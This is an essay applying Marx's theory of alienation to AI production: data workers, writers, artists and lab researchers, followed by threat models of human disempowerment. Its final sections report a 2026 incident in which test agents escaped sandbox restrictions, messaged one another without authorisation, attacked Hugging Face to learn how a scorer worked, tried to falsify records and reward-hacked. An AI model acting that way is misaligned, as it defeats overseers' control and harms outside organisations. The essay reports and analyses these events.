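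Bárzana thinks the Manuscripts already describe human beings as having no fixed pattern. He calls it a "disastrous" mistake to equate species-being with human nature, since an animal that is aware of its species no longer has to repeat what the species prescribes. He also cites an 1843 letter to Ruge in which Marx refuses to confront the world with ready-made principles and demand that it kneel. On this reading, Marx has no picture of the complete human being with which to compare the weaver. He describes a process that has run out of control, and a human society is whatever people would have if they brought that process under control together.

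That removes the fixed pattern, but Katerina and Laura could still resume their argument. Nobody controls the weather either, and that alone doesn't make anyone alienated. Bárzana must think it matters that people control what they themselves produce, but he gives little reason why, except that the process is "unbridled".

A reason to object to alienated labour might come from history instead of human nature. Suther, in *The Post-History of Alienation*, argues that when labourers ceased to be serfs, their freedom brought a new shared ideal of a self-determined life. Work in the mill falls short of that ideal. A textile worker can say why he presses one button and not another, and why he comes to work at all, but he can't identify with the purpose of the whole operation, which is the growth of capital. This is awkward for defenders of the mill, because they usually appeal to the same ideal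 when they praise the free labour market. The argument is weaker against someone who never shared the ideal, such as a landowner who thinks that weavers are there to take orders.

### The postman's afternoons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Marx overrates creative work and underrates leisure. Suppose a postman walks the same round every morning, thinking about nothing in particular, then gets home by two and spends his afternoons with a choir. Offered more interesting work with longer hours, he declines. Many people are like him. If free creative work is the human essence, his life is poorer than he believes.

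The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi has tried to keep alienation without telling people like him how to live. In a book that appeared in English in 2014, she defines it as a failure of "appropriation", by which she means making one's actions, roles and desires one's own. People fail at this in four main ways:

- They may feel powerless, as if their life were running without them.
- They may be unable to recognise themselves in a role they play.
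- They may experience some of their own desires as foreign.
- They may become indifferent to projects that used to matter to them.

Jaeggi asks how people came to their way of life and how they relate to it, and leaves its content up to them. For her, a postman who chose his round and his afternoons, and can stand behind the choice, is not alienated, but he is alienated if he drifted into the job at eighteen and feels that somebody else has been living his life.

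The Stanford entry raises three doubts. To begin with, governing one's own life may itself be an account of what people essentially are, only a thinner one, and plenty of people would sooner follow a tradition or their family's wishes. Then there is the question of authority. Jaeggi can point out that modern culture already values self-determination, but a culture can value something that isn't worth much. This applies to Suther's argument as well. The remaining doubt is the serious one for a follower of Marx. Her examples concern people's thoughts and dispositions more than the structure of their society, so the cure might seem to be a change of attitude. A weaver who was thoroughly at one with her job would still get £5 instead of £6 when the new loom arrived. (The entry adds that Jaeggi's later work may help her to answer this.)

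Others have objected that Marx's theory doesn't account for good jobs. *Estranged Labour* seems to imply that everyone who works for a wage is alienated, and *Theorising meaningful non-alienated labour* (2024) calls this too abstract for a century of service work. The article relies on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who used "practice" for a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, and with rewards that people can get only by doing it well. People can earn money in many ways, but they have to play chess to enjoy a brilliant attack. The article's examples are practising medicine in a public hospital and working as an engineer for a private company.

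This claim has to be right about some doctors, and Brixel and Kandiyali could accept much of it, since both allow that paid work can be unalienated in important respects. It also suggests a standard that doesn't come from human nature. If a hospital cuts consultations to ten minutes, and its doctors know that a proper diagnosis often takes twenty, they can tell what has gone wrong by the standards of medicine. Neither they nor their patients need a theory of the human essence to see it.

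But the standard applies only to the extent that the work is a practice. Tying broken threads involves hardly any excellence that the mill could corrupt, so a MacIntyrean would have least to say about the workers Marx was most worried about. The article also describes practices as small islands under pressure from institutions that maximise profit. An engineer in such a practice may love her work and do it superbly, and still have no say when that pressure grows.

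### Did Marx give the theory up?

The French Communist philosopher Louis Althusser (1918–1990) argued in *For Marx* (1965) that Marx himself dropped the theory. He claimed that Marx's thought went through an "epistemological break" around 1845, and that by the time Marx wrote *Capital* he was asking different questions and using different concepts. If Althusser was right, Marx's readers have less reason to rescue the theory.

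According to Suther, Althusser reads the Manuscripts as a story in which humanity starts with a social essence, loses it by putting it into private property, and recovers it when the workers take that property back. Althusser objects that this story fixes the ending in advance, whereas real history consists of particular struggles, a few of which produce something new. This is a good point, and it would hold even if people did have an essence. Knowing that humanity must lose and recover its essence wouldn't help a historian explain why the weavers in one valley rebelled and those in the next did not.

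The dispute became political early. Musto (2021), in *Alienation Redux*, quotes Althusser as saying that any discussion of Marx's early works "is a political discussion". He groups Althusser with the Soviet scholars, who had reason to avoid the subject because their governments claimed to have abolished alienation. The critic Fredric Jameson, whom Suther follows here, thought Althusser's real target was Stalinism and its theory that history moves automatically through set stages. Musto and Jameson may both be right about some of the people involved, but these political motives don't show what Marx went on to think.

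Marx's later writings make the argument without the 1844 idea of human nature. The word "alienation" becomes rare after 1844, and in *The German Ideology* he and Engels introduce "estrangement" with a sarcastic remark that philosophers will understand it. Yet the same passage argues that people's combined productive force appears to them as an alien power outside them, whose origin they don't know and whose course they can't steer, because they did not choose to cooperate. Marx and Engels trace this to the division of labour and make no appeal to a lost essence. The lectures about the silk weaver, which Marx gave to German workers in Brussels and turned into articles in 1849, don't use the word "alienation". Musto thinks it would have sounded too abstract to that audience.

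The word returns in the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks of 1857–58 in which Marx began to work towards *Capital*. There he says that people who depend on one another for everything experience this dependence as something foreign, in the form of prices. The weavers who all wove more and ruined themselves were in this position. He also says that workers reproduce the looms and materials as somebody else's property, until "capital turns into capitalist". In 1844 he had looked for the person who owned the product. Now he treats the owner as the form capital takes in relation to the worker, which better explains why a mill owner must buy the same kind of loom as his rival or close.

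In a manuscript of 1863–64, written for *Capital* but left out, Marx describes the capitalist's rule as that of "dead labour over the living". He says that capital, like money, is a relation between people that looks like a property of things. He also explains how the workers' own strength comes to look like the owner's. Ten weavers, a dyer and a mechanic under one roof make more cloth than they could separately. They have that extra ability only while they work together, so it seems to belong to the mill. Marx says the same about science and machinery.

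In 1867, twenty-three years after the Manuscripts, Marx still used Feuerbach's religious believer as his model of someone ruled by their own creation. In *Capital*, he compares rule by the products of the hand with rule by the products of the brain.

The explanation around the model had changed a great deal. In 1844 Marx derived private property from the worker's estrangement from himself, and his argument relied on species-being. In *Capital* the alien power comes from exchange and wage labour, and the theory of surplus value explains where the owner's £4 comes from. Marx also came to think that the way out would take longer, and that capitalism itself had to prepare it by bringing workers together and developing machinery that they could use only in common. Musto criticises readers who piece together Marx's views using quotations from different decades. That is a risk here because the phrases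 of 1844 and 1867 sound alike, although only the later ones have an economic theory behind them.

The idea of human nature did not disappear completely either. In *Capital*, Marx writes that a worker who cooperates with others by plan develops "the capabilities of his species", and he describes a higher society that aims at the full and free development of everyone. These are hopes about what people could become, and Marx's account of how capital rules people would still work without them. Althusser was therefore right that the explanation changed, but wrong if he meant that Marx also dropped the idea of an alien power.

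### What is left without an essence

A reader who doesn't believe in human essences can keep the idea of an alien power by measuring its harm against purposes that people actually have. The weaver wants £6, the doctors want twenty minutes with a patient, and the chemist wants a treatment for malaria. In each case one can ask whether these people helped to make or sustain what stands in their way, whether any of them can control it alone, and whether it sets back something they care about. This is compatible with Stirner's view that people have purposes but that Man cannot set them.

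Such a reader has to give up Marx's claim that all wage workers are alienated because they are wage workers. Whether the postman is alienated then depends on what happens to his afternoons. If a manager doubles his round to match a competitor, he has a complaint, and it has nothing to do with creativity. Until then, the theory gives no grounds for saying that he is missing something. The reader also has to give up the promise that one change would end alienation for everyone, since people's purposes differ and a change that helps the weaver may not help the chemist.

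Without its idea of human nature, the theory is close to Marx's later account of fetishism. Some would say it no longer describes alienation, because alienation is by definition a separation of things that belong together. But people and their joint products do belong together in the modest sense that the products wouldn't exist without the people, and the people have to live with the results.

Measuring harm by people's actual wants works least well when they have adapted to their conditions. A weaver who has never expected more than £5 and a bell at six in the morning may have no purpose that the mill frustrates. Marx could still say in 1844 that she was alienated. Someone who goes by her actual wants has to say that she isn't, or else ask what she would want if she knew how the mill worked and had somewhere else to go. The second option is better, though it relies on a judgement about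 which of her wants to trust. Without it, a mill owner could cure alienation by persuading his weavers to want less instead of giving them more control.

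## Who makes an AI system, and what is alien to them about it?

The owner of a large AI model can't point to the people who made it, as a mill owner in 1844 could point to the weavers who made his cloth, because most of the people whose work went into the model have never dealt with the company, and many don't know that they contributed. Anyone who asks whether the model is an alien power over its makers first has to work out who those makers are.

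### How people make a model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers that a computer uses to calculate which words are likely to follow the words a user has typed. The numbers start out random. Developers run a huge amount of text through the program, which predicts each next word, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Models that make pictures are trained on existing pictures.

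So the first makers are the people who produced the text and pictures, including novelists, journalists, Wikipedia editors and people who once answered a question on a forum. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), five of the six developers it covers acknowledge training on public material from the internet, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta say they also license data. Companies usually disclose little about their datasets (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), so a novelist may be unable to find out whether her books were included.

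A program trained only in this way continues a passage plausibly but often fails to answer a question usefully. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers, pick the better of two answers, and try to provoke bad ones. The developers then adjust the numbers again to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Anthropic says, in a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), that outside platforms engage and manage these workers. For one early project, more than 70 per cent of the company's raters had a university education.

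Researchers and engineers design the program, choose the data and run the training. They are the makers the public hears about, but *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes them as a small fraction of the workforce and attributes most of the labour to badly paid people who do small tasks through online platforms. Owners and investors pay for wages, electricity and computer chips. Marx would count the chips as stored-up labour, because other workers made them. The company owns the trained model, which is a list of numbers.

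A model can answer questions about both law and joinery, which a lawyer or a carpenter alone could not, because people in both trades have written things down. This resembles Feuerbach's God, who combines powers that each believer has only in part. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) explains it with Marx's idea that knowledge people build up together can take the form of a machine and then look like the machine's own power. Cao adds that being able to use a model does not mean controlling it, since the company sets the price, the limits and the rules. Nieto, in *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, goes further and argues that under capitalism the human capacities in these models return to dominate the people they came from. How far that is true depends on which people are meant.

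### Data workers

The people who label and rate data are the closest to Marx's weavers, since they sell their time and someone else owns the result. For a feature in *The Verge*, Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than thirty of them, many of whom worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. One was Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85 per cent of her work in a year and blamed AI for it. She took a job tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, along with about 5,000 other people. In November Mercor ended the project and invited them to a new one at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job.

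Lindsay was in the position of the weaver who accepted £5 because others would have, and so were the screenwriters and journalists in Dzieza's article. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said that a project demanded more and paid less as it went on. His sample was mostly people with fresh grievances against one firm, so it can't show how common such cuts are. But Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found that the firms supplying data work are in a similarly weak position. Her research for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, traced at least thirty firms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such a supplier may depend on one customer for between 14 and 48 per cent of its revenue. American workers at one of them, Appen, won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour on a Google project, and a year later Google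 ended the contract. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and nothing proves that the rise was the reason, but workers who hear about it will be more hesitant to ask for another.

Marx's weaver could see her cloth, but some of the people who help build AI don't know what they are making, so the product is alien to them in a way Marx did not consider. Dzieza describes Ernest, a former tutor who lost his job to a chatbot and now marks, to the millisecond, when people in audio clips start and stop speaking. He guesses that this will help a chatbot converse naturally, but nobody has told him. Managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and workers who find out its name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Ulbricht's *AI Under Capital* applies Marx's account of alienation to such workers, who "do not see the outcome of their productive acts".

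The secrecy extends to the worker's own life. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) draws on interviews with data labellers and content moderators by Equidem, a labour-rights organisation. Onyango, a young Kenyan labeller, said he could not talk about his work even to his family because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. In Colombia, 75 of the 105 workers the researchers approached declined to speak, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers blamed the agreements. Among those who did talk, the researchers documented more than sixty cases of severe psychological harm, including depression and suicidal thoughts, which they link to videos of murder, rape and child abuse. Those who spoke may have been worse off than the rest, or less frightened, so the number is weak evidence of how common the harm is. It also includes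 moderators, many of whom screen social media and do not train models.

Marx wrote that in his work the worker belongs to someone else. At Mercor, a program called Insightful recorded everything that Chris, a former television writer, did on his computer. It could mark time as "unproductive", and the company could then dock his pay. Afraid of losing the work, he switched the program off while he read his instructions, so he worked those minutes without pay.

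Some of the tasks come close to what Marx meant by losing one's species-being. Mercor's workers may have to write a "reasoning trace", in which they solve a problem and set out every step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The worker sells her ability to reflect on her own activity, which Marx's beavers lack, and has to present it as the machine's. Some people would enjoy this, as some enjoy writing exam questions. The work is alienated in Brixel's sense only if they do it for the pay alone, though most of Dzieza's workers seem to have had little choice about that.

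They also meet one another mainly as rivals. One worker said that when new tasks appeared, everyone went at them "like piranhas". When Lindsay's project reopened at the lower rate, the company had removed the option of messaging a colleague. In a survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), 52 per cent thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent thought they were training it to replace their own. These workers may be wrong, but those who expect AI to replace them are helping to build what they see as a competitor.

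Sachenbacher, in *Reclaiming Scientific Inquiry as a Tool for Workers' Struggle*, gives the fullest Marxist account of this group. He worked on the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers from thirteen countries study their own jobs. Their reports describe wage theft, tight monitoring and isolation. He argues that machinery contains the accumulated knowledge of many workers and confronts them as an alien power, which estranges them from their work, from themselves and from one another. He also thinks that AI has produced little real growth and that claims about its abilities are largely hype. These claims are in tension, because a machine that can do little can't easily compete with workers. He might reply that employers can still threaten workers with replacement. Chris faced more than a threat, since he discovered that the show he used to write for was drafting its episodes with ChatGPT.

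Not all of these workers dislike what they do. Katya, a writer whose field had shrunk because of AI, enjoyed her first project at Mercor, which she said was "like having a real job", until the company cancelled it without warning. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) reports that African data workers campaigning for better conditions want employers to recognise their work as skilled and treat them accordingly, and that they do not reject the work itself. Some employers have begun to respond. Appen told SOMO that it now pays at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI, another supplier, said that its contributors choose when and how much they work.

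Decent pay, warning before a project ends and permission to talk to a therapist would meet most of these workers' complaints, and a company could grant all three without giving up its model. Marx would call this better payment for the slave, but his view should not settle what the workers want. These changes would not help the people who think they are training their replacements.

### Writers and artists

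A novelist whose books are in a training set is a counterexample to Marx's claim that a product can be alien only if the activity of making it was already alien. She wrote the books in her own time because she wanted them to exist, and she still owns the copyright. She sold no labour to the AI company and may not have heard of it. If something is now alien to her, the alienation did not begin in her work.

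A company copies the work of a great many writers and uses the copies to train a model that can write to a customer's description. The writers still have their work, but the model belongs to someone else, runs without them and may take their customers. So if writers have an alien product, it is the model. It is their product only in the way that capital is the workers' product, because they made it together and each contributed very little.

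Marxists disagree about whether people whose online activity supplies data for AI have worked for the companies that use it. Casilli (2024), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that online platforms profit from users' labour whether or not the users recognise it as labour. Kirk, in *The Fetish of Autonomy*, counts scraped books and forum posts as stored-up, or "dead", labour, which companies now keep for themselves inside their models. Sachenbacher argues that the traces people leave online are not productive labour in Marx's sense, because nobody has hired them, and that these traces gain value only when data workers process them.

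Much of this is a dispute about Marx's later theory of surplus value, which the 1844 account does not need. In the 1844 account, what matters is whether people have put their abilities into a lasting object. A novel qualifies, and so does a careful answer on a forum, but a record of which advertisement someone clicked does not. Kirk and Casilli are therefore right about writers, although Casilli is too generous in counting most of what people do online as labour.

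In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024, only one of whom lived mainly from art. The artists called training without permission "stealing" and "theft". One of them feared that a forgotten blog from 2013 might be in a model's training data, and did not trust companies to respect a request to leave it out. Another compared training with tracing, which fan artists condemn unless the person who drew the original offered it for that purpose. The researchers acknowledge that their volunteers were unusually hostile to AI, so the study can show why some artists object but not how many do. The researchers also interpreted the answers through a theorist who already saw queer art as a refusal of capitalist alienation.

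Their reasons are nevertheless close to Marx's notes on Mill. Several of the artists give their work away. One makes pottery for friends to remind them that they are loved, and another crochets presents because, he says, American men are not taught to appreciate their friends. Marx imagined production of this kind, but a model trained on the work breaks the link between the maker and the person who enjoys it. Somebody may get a picture that draws heavily on the potter's prints, and neither will ever know. This is alienation from other people, and it can happen even though the potter was never alienated while working.

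One artist thought asking permission would help but not be enough, since people might use the model to make pictures that demean others. Payment would not address that concern either, because she cares about the effects of her work and cannot influence them once it is in a model.

Courts have dealt with the narrower question of whether training infringes copyright, and two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on it in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, mainly because they had produced too little evidence that its model hurt the market for their books.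 He also said that such training would be illegal in many circumstances.

In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether an AI model contains the work it was trained on. The High Court in London decided that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, since they could reproduce them. Both are trial court decisions, which other judges need not follow.

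The settlement compensated authors for how Anthropic obtained their books, not for the models it trained on them. On Alsup's reasoning, if a company buys one copy of a novel and trains on it, the novelist is owed only her royalty on that sale. Her position is like that of a shepherd who sells his wool to a mill at the market price and has no claim on the cloth.

### Laboratory researchers

Researchers at the companies that build these models are like the chemist who loved her job. They are well paid, their work is difficult and absorbing, and many of them believe in it. If alienation is a feeling, few of them can feel it much. They hardly seem alienated in the objective sense either, since few jobs let people use their powers more fully.

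Many people who build AI systems also own shares in their employers, so they don't fit Marx's division between workers and owners. Suppose a researcher holds 0.01 per cent of a company worth $300 billion. Her shares are worth $30 million, so part of what her employer keeps from her work comes back to her, and she never has to accept a bad job offer. But if every share carries one vote, the other owners have 9,999 votes for each of hers. She can't decide whether the company releases a model, who may buy it, or what they may use it for, so the model isn't hers in the sense that mattered to Marx.

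She may not notice the lack of control, because her employer gives her so much freedom from day to day. The Marxist writer Andrew Friedman called this arrangement "responsible autonomy", which allows workers some discretion so that they will use their initiative for the firm, and distinguished it from direct control, which treats them like machines (Qin and Cheon, *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, 2026). Michael Burawoy, also a Marxist, found that workers in a machine shop turned their production quotas into a game and got real satisfaction from winning it. By playing, they came to accept the system that set the quotas. A laboratory whose staff compete to beat a rival's score on a public test offers a similar game.

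This is a plausible account of some people, but if unhappy workers are alienated and happy ones have been won over, no observation could count against it. It needs independent evidence, and the best place to look is a case where researchers and their company want different things.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, which he did within days. No weavers in 1844 could have done this, and it suggests that researchers who act together have considerable power over their company. (A planned sale of employees' shares was also at risk, so the letter doesn't show how many of them were thinking of their work.) In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of departing employees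 who would not promise never to criticise it. The company dropped the clause after her report. Until then, the shares that were supposed to make employees part-owners also gave the company power over them. A Kenyan labeller who talks about his work may lose his only income, while a researcher would have lost a fortune she could probably do without, but both contracts were meant to keep people quiet.

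Suppose a researcher joined her laboratory to make AI systems safe, and it releases a model before she thinks it is ready. Her purpose now differs from the laboratory's, as the chemist's differed from her employer's when her manager closed the malaria project. She can resign, but the laboratory will keep the model and someone else will take over her work. She is alienated only in that she lacks control over something she helped to make and cares about. A colleague who only wanted interesting problems and a good salary has lost nothing he valued, and there is little reason to call him alienated without relying on Marx's idea of human nature.

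Researchers are also cut off from the other people who make the system. They see annotators' work as columns of labels, and the annotators know them only as the client. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) notes that annotation usually removes data from its context and that annotators have little control over the process. This separation doesn't harm researchers much, but it may make their models worse if annotators who saw that a category made no sense had no way to tell them. The separation can be repaired, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that several industry teams have tried better channels between engineers and annotators, along with new pay structures and mental-health support.

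### The four forms side by side

| Group | Product | Activity | Species-being | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers | The company owns it, and they often don't know what it is | A client sets the task and software times it | They sell their own reasoning, mostly in order to live | They compete for tasks and may not discuss them |
| Writers and artists | They keep their works, and the company owns the model | Their own | Intact while they worked | Users benefit without knowing whose work they are using |
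| Laboratory researchers | The company owns it, and shares bring income but little say | Largely their own, within aims the company sets | They use their abilities fully, though perhaps for someone else's purpose | Contractors stand between them and the data workers |

Only the first row shows all four forms of alienation even roughly as Marx described them. The second row is a problem for anyone who thinks the four forms always occur together. Neither Bárzana's sale of the activity nor Brixel's incentive applies to a novelist who wrote what she wanted to write. Her case better fits Marx's later work, in which the combined abilities of many people come to look like the power of whoever brings them together.

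### Is there anything special about AI here?

Someone might accept everything in the table and still object that little of it is new. Data work is badly paid piecework. Frederick Taylor timed factory workers, and offices later counted clerks' keystrokes. Authors have complained about copyists for centuries. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, concedes much of this. He writes that worries about consent and ownership are "not unique to generative AI", although a model that imitates human work can intensify them by making the connection to the original workers more obvious.

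Marx could agree with the objection as far as wage labour is concerned, since he never claimed that alienation needed a new kind of machine. But the weaver's work only paid for the loom that weakened her position, whereas Mercor's screenwriters also teach the machine how to do what they do. One veteran of the industry called it "the largest harvesting of human expertise ever attempted". The laboratories sometimes want only tasks at which their models still fail, so workers who do the job well use up the supply of similar jobs. This may not reduce work overall, since demand for training data has been growing and new failures may turn up as quickly as old ones disappear.

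The objection that people also learn from other people's books is harder to answer. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren taught to write well might grow up to write competing books. Chhabria thought this a bad comparison, because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works in almost no time. He was right about the scale, but Marx would also have noticed who owns the resulting ability. A child who learns to write from a novel owns the ability she gains, and it adds to what people in general can do. When a company trains a model on the same novel, the company owns the ability and can charge people to use it. This complaint is much weaker against companies that publish their models for anyone to run. OpenAI's terms of use also forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, so a novelist who subscribes may not train such a model on that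 output, even though the company may have trained its own model on her novels.

A plagiarist needs the particular book he copies, so its author has something to withhold. But a model draws a little from each of millions of works, so no single author can affect it by refusing. The potter whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed has stopped putting work online and now shows it only in person. The potter has lost an audience as a result, while the companies have lost only a few pictures.

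## Can an AI system itself be the alien power?

The potter, the novelist and the labellers all have complaints against the companies that own the models. Marx would have expected this, because he argued that only another human being, not gods or nature, could be the alien power over the worker. But he did not consider products that act on their own. A loom does only what its weaver makes it do, but an AI agent carries out many-step tasks by itself and can do things that neither its owner nor its user asked for.

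Suppose a man sets up an AI agent to run an online shop and then dies without heirs. The agent goes on ordering stock, paying couriers and renewing the lease, and until somebody notices, the couriers work for no living person. A court would eventually hand the shop to the state, and Marx would again be right that only people can be the alien power. But his list of candidates for that power depended on what products could do in 1844, when none could run a shop by itself.

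Writers disagree about whose power people face in AI. Some say it is the owners' power, some say it comes from a system that controls the owners too, and some think an AI agent could have power of its own.

### The owner's power

Kirk calls AI a fetish in Marx's sense, because it seems to think and develop by itself but depends on people's labour. He adds that executives and company founders have an interest in keeping up this appearance. For example, when a firm announces that AI has made three hundred clerks redundant, it passes off its managers' decision as technological progress, though they could have shortened everyone's working week instead.

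Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture on theories of automation, gives a historical reason for the same view. He follows Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, who observed that once a manufacturer has divided a job into simple steps, he can see how a machine might perform them. Machines therefore copy an existing arrangement of human work. Pasquinelli thinks AI copies the arrangement of a whole society's work, and he concludes that automation "is never autonomous". His main evidence is model collapse, the loss of quality when developers train a model on text generated by other models. If developers always need new human writing, their machines will always depend on people.

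AI depends on human labour, but that doesn't show that it has no power of its own. In Marx's account capital depends on labour too, and it is still an alien power over the workers. Pasquinelli also overestimated the effects of model collapse. He said in November 2025 that language models were "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs", and eight months later agents that OpenAI was testing found previously unknown security flaws. Kirk grants that a future AI might do the hidden labour that today's systems need. If that happened, his argument against autonomy would fail, but he could still ask who owned the system and who profited from it.

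### A power over the owners

The title of *Inhuman Power* (2019), by the Marxists Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, echoes Marx's phrase for what rules the capitalist as well as the worker. The book treats AI as a weapon of capital in general more than of any particular company. It also takes seriously the possibility that a sufficiently general AI could do everything workers do, so that capital could keep growing without human beings.

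On this view, the owners of an AI company are like the mill owner who has to buy the new loom because his rival has one. A laboratory might want to spend six more months testing a model when a competitor releases a similar one. If it waits, customers will leave and investors will complain. Its directors still make the decision, but competition has made it much harder for them to choose to wait.

Nieto also sees language models as dominating the people whose abilities went into them, and he describes how they come to dominate people who only use them. He borrows from the sociologist Elena Esposito the idea that a language model takes part in communication without understanding it. Its makers want it to produce sentences they can't predict, within limits they set, which she calls "controlled lack of control". Users adapt by learning which requests work, choosing and revising text instead of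 composing it, and writing more lists, because software handles lists easily. A clerk whose letters change this way can blame a company for the price of the software, but hardly anyone decided how she would write.

Nieto nevertheless denies that the models are "external threats or autonomous intelligences". He says the domination lies in the social relations around them, so he would agree with Kirk that people mislead themselves when they fear the machine. Unlike Kirk, he counts habits that no owner planned as part of the alien power.

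### Losing influence without an enemy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever turned against it. The paper starts from the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on people. A clerk can buy coffee because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep them reasonably content. The paper notes that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and that labour's share of national income there has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

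Suppose that firms which let AI systems do the work and make the decisions outcompete firms that insist on using people. Workers would then receive a smaller share of the money, so their wishes would have less effect on what the economy produces. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues think already happens in states that live on oil. It could replace lost wages by paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. All this could happen, Kulveit and colleagues write, "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". People might grow richer while losing influence, but in the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or other necessities.

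Even with the new loom, the weaver's employer still needed some weavers, and Marx thought workers could one day use that need against the owners. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which owners no longer need workers. Owners are at risk too, because one who insists on making his own decisions may lose to a rival who lets software make them.

The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all mental work. Earlier machines replaced them in particular tasks, and labour's share of income hardly moved. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. It is also unclear who would end up with the power. If shareholders still own the AI systems and spend the profits, most people lose influence and a few gain it, as in the case of Kirk's owner but on a much larger scale.

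Kulveit and colleagues answer that nobody could effectively oversee AI work on that scale and at that speed, so power might pass out of the owners' hands as well. They add in one sentence that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves", which is the least developed claim in the paper. Such a system would be like the dead man's shop, but with no court to step in.

### The attack on Hugging Face

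In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what they were capable of. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round these restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI says that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

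OpenAI let in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority did not exchange messages this way.

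METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. Many of them had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they acted on this. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they gained nothing by the attack.

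Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Greenblatt (2026), whose summary shares its title with METR's report, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They did try to falsify records of what they had done, but to fool the scorer. These findings are limited because the investigators looked at a single week, OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR itself calls "often-unreliable".

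Anthropic had a similar problem. At the end of July, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI found that an agent in a training run had again got past its internet restrictions and had asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools.

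### Whose ends were they?

OpenAI had given the agents their tasks and trained its models to score well, but the agents pursued the score in a way that nobody at the company wanted. OpenAI calls this reward hacking. It looks a lot like working only for the wage, as when a weaver paid by the yard stretches the cloth to earn more.

Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped one another when doing so didn't help their own tasks. Several cut their own runs short to get information for the group. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated over the attack because it lacked authorisation, but went ahead when another agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline. No person had given that order. Other agents saw the same messages and refused, and one called what was going on "clearly unethical".

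A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, and suggested that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating, hiding things and influencing the scorer helped. This fits the main motive that METR found. It fits the help for other agents less well, though OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorised messages grew out of its training of agents to work in teams. So even the most surprising behaviour probably came from people's work. That doesn't make the system's purposes those people's own, just as children learn to speak from their parents but use the language to say things their parents never taught them and would rather not hear.

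### Was it like the loom?

The agents were independent of OpenAI in one way that a loom is not independent of its owner, since they chose means that OpenAI's staff would have forbidden. But they were less independent than a market, because nobody can switch off a market price, whereas OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, the same day a security alert drew attention to the agents. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, though, and the people who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't understand its cause. For several weeks, the company could have stopped the agents but didn't know it needed to.

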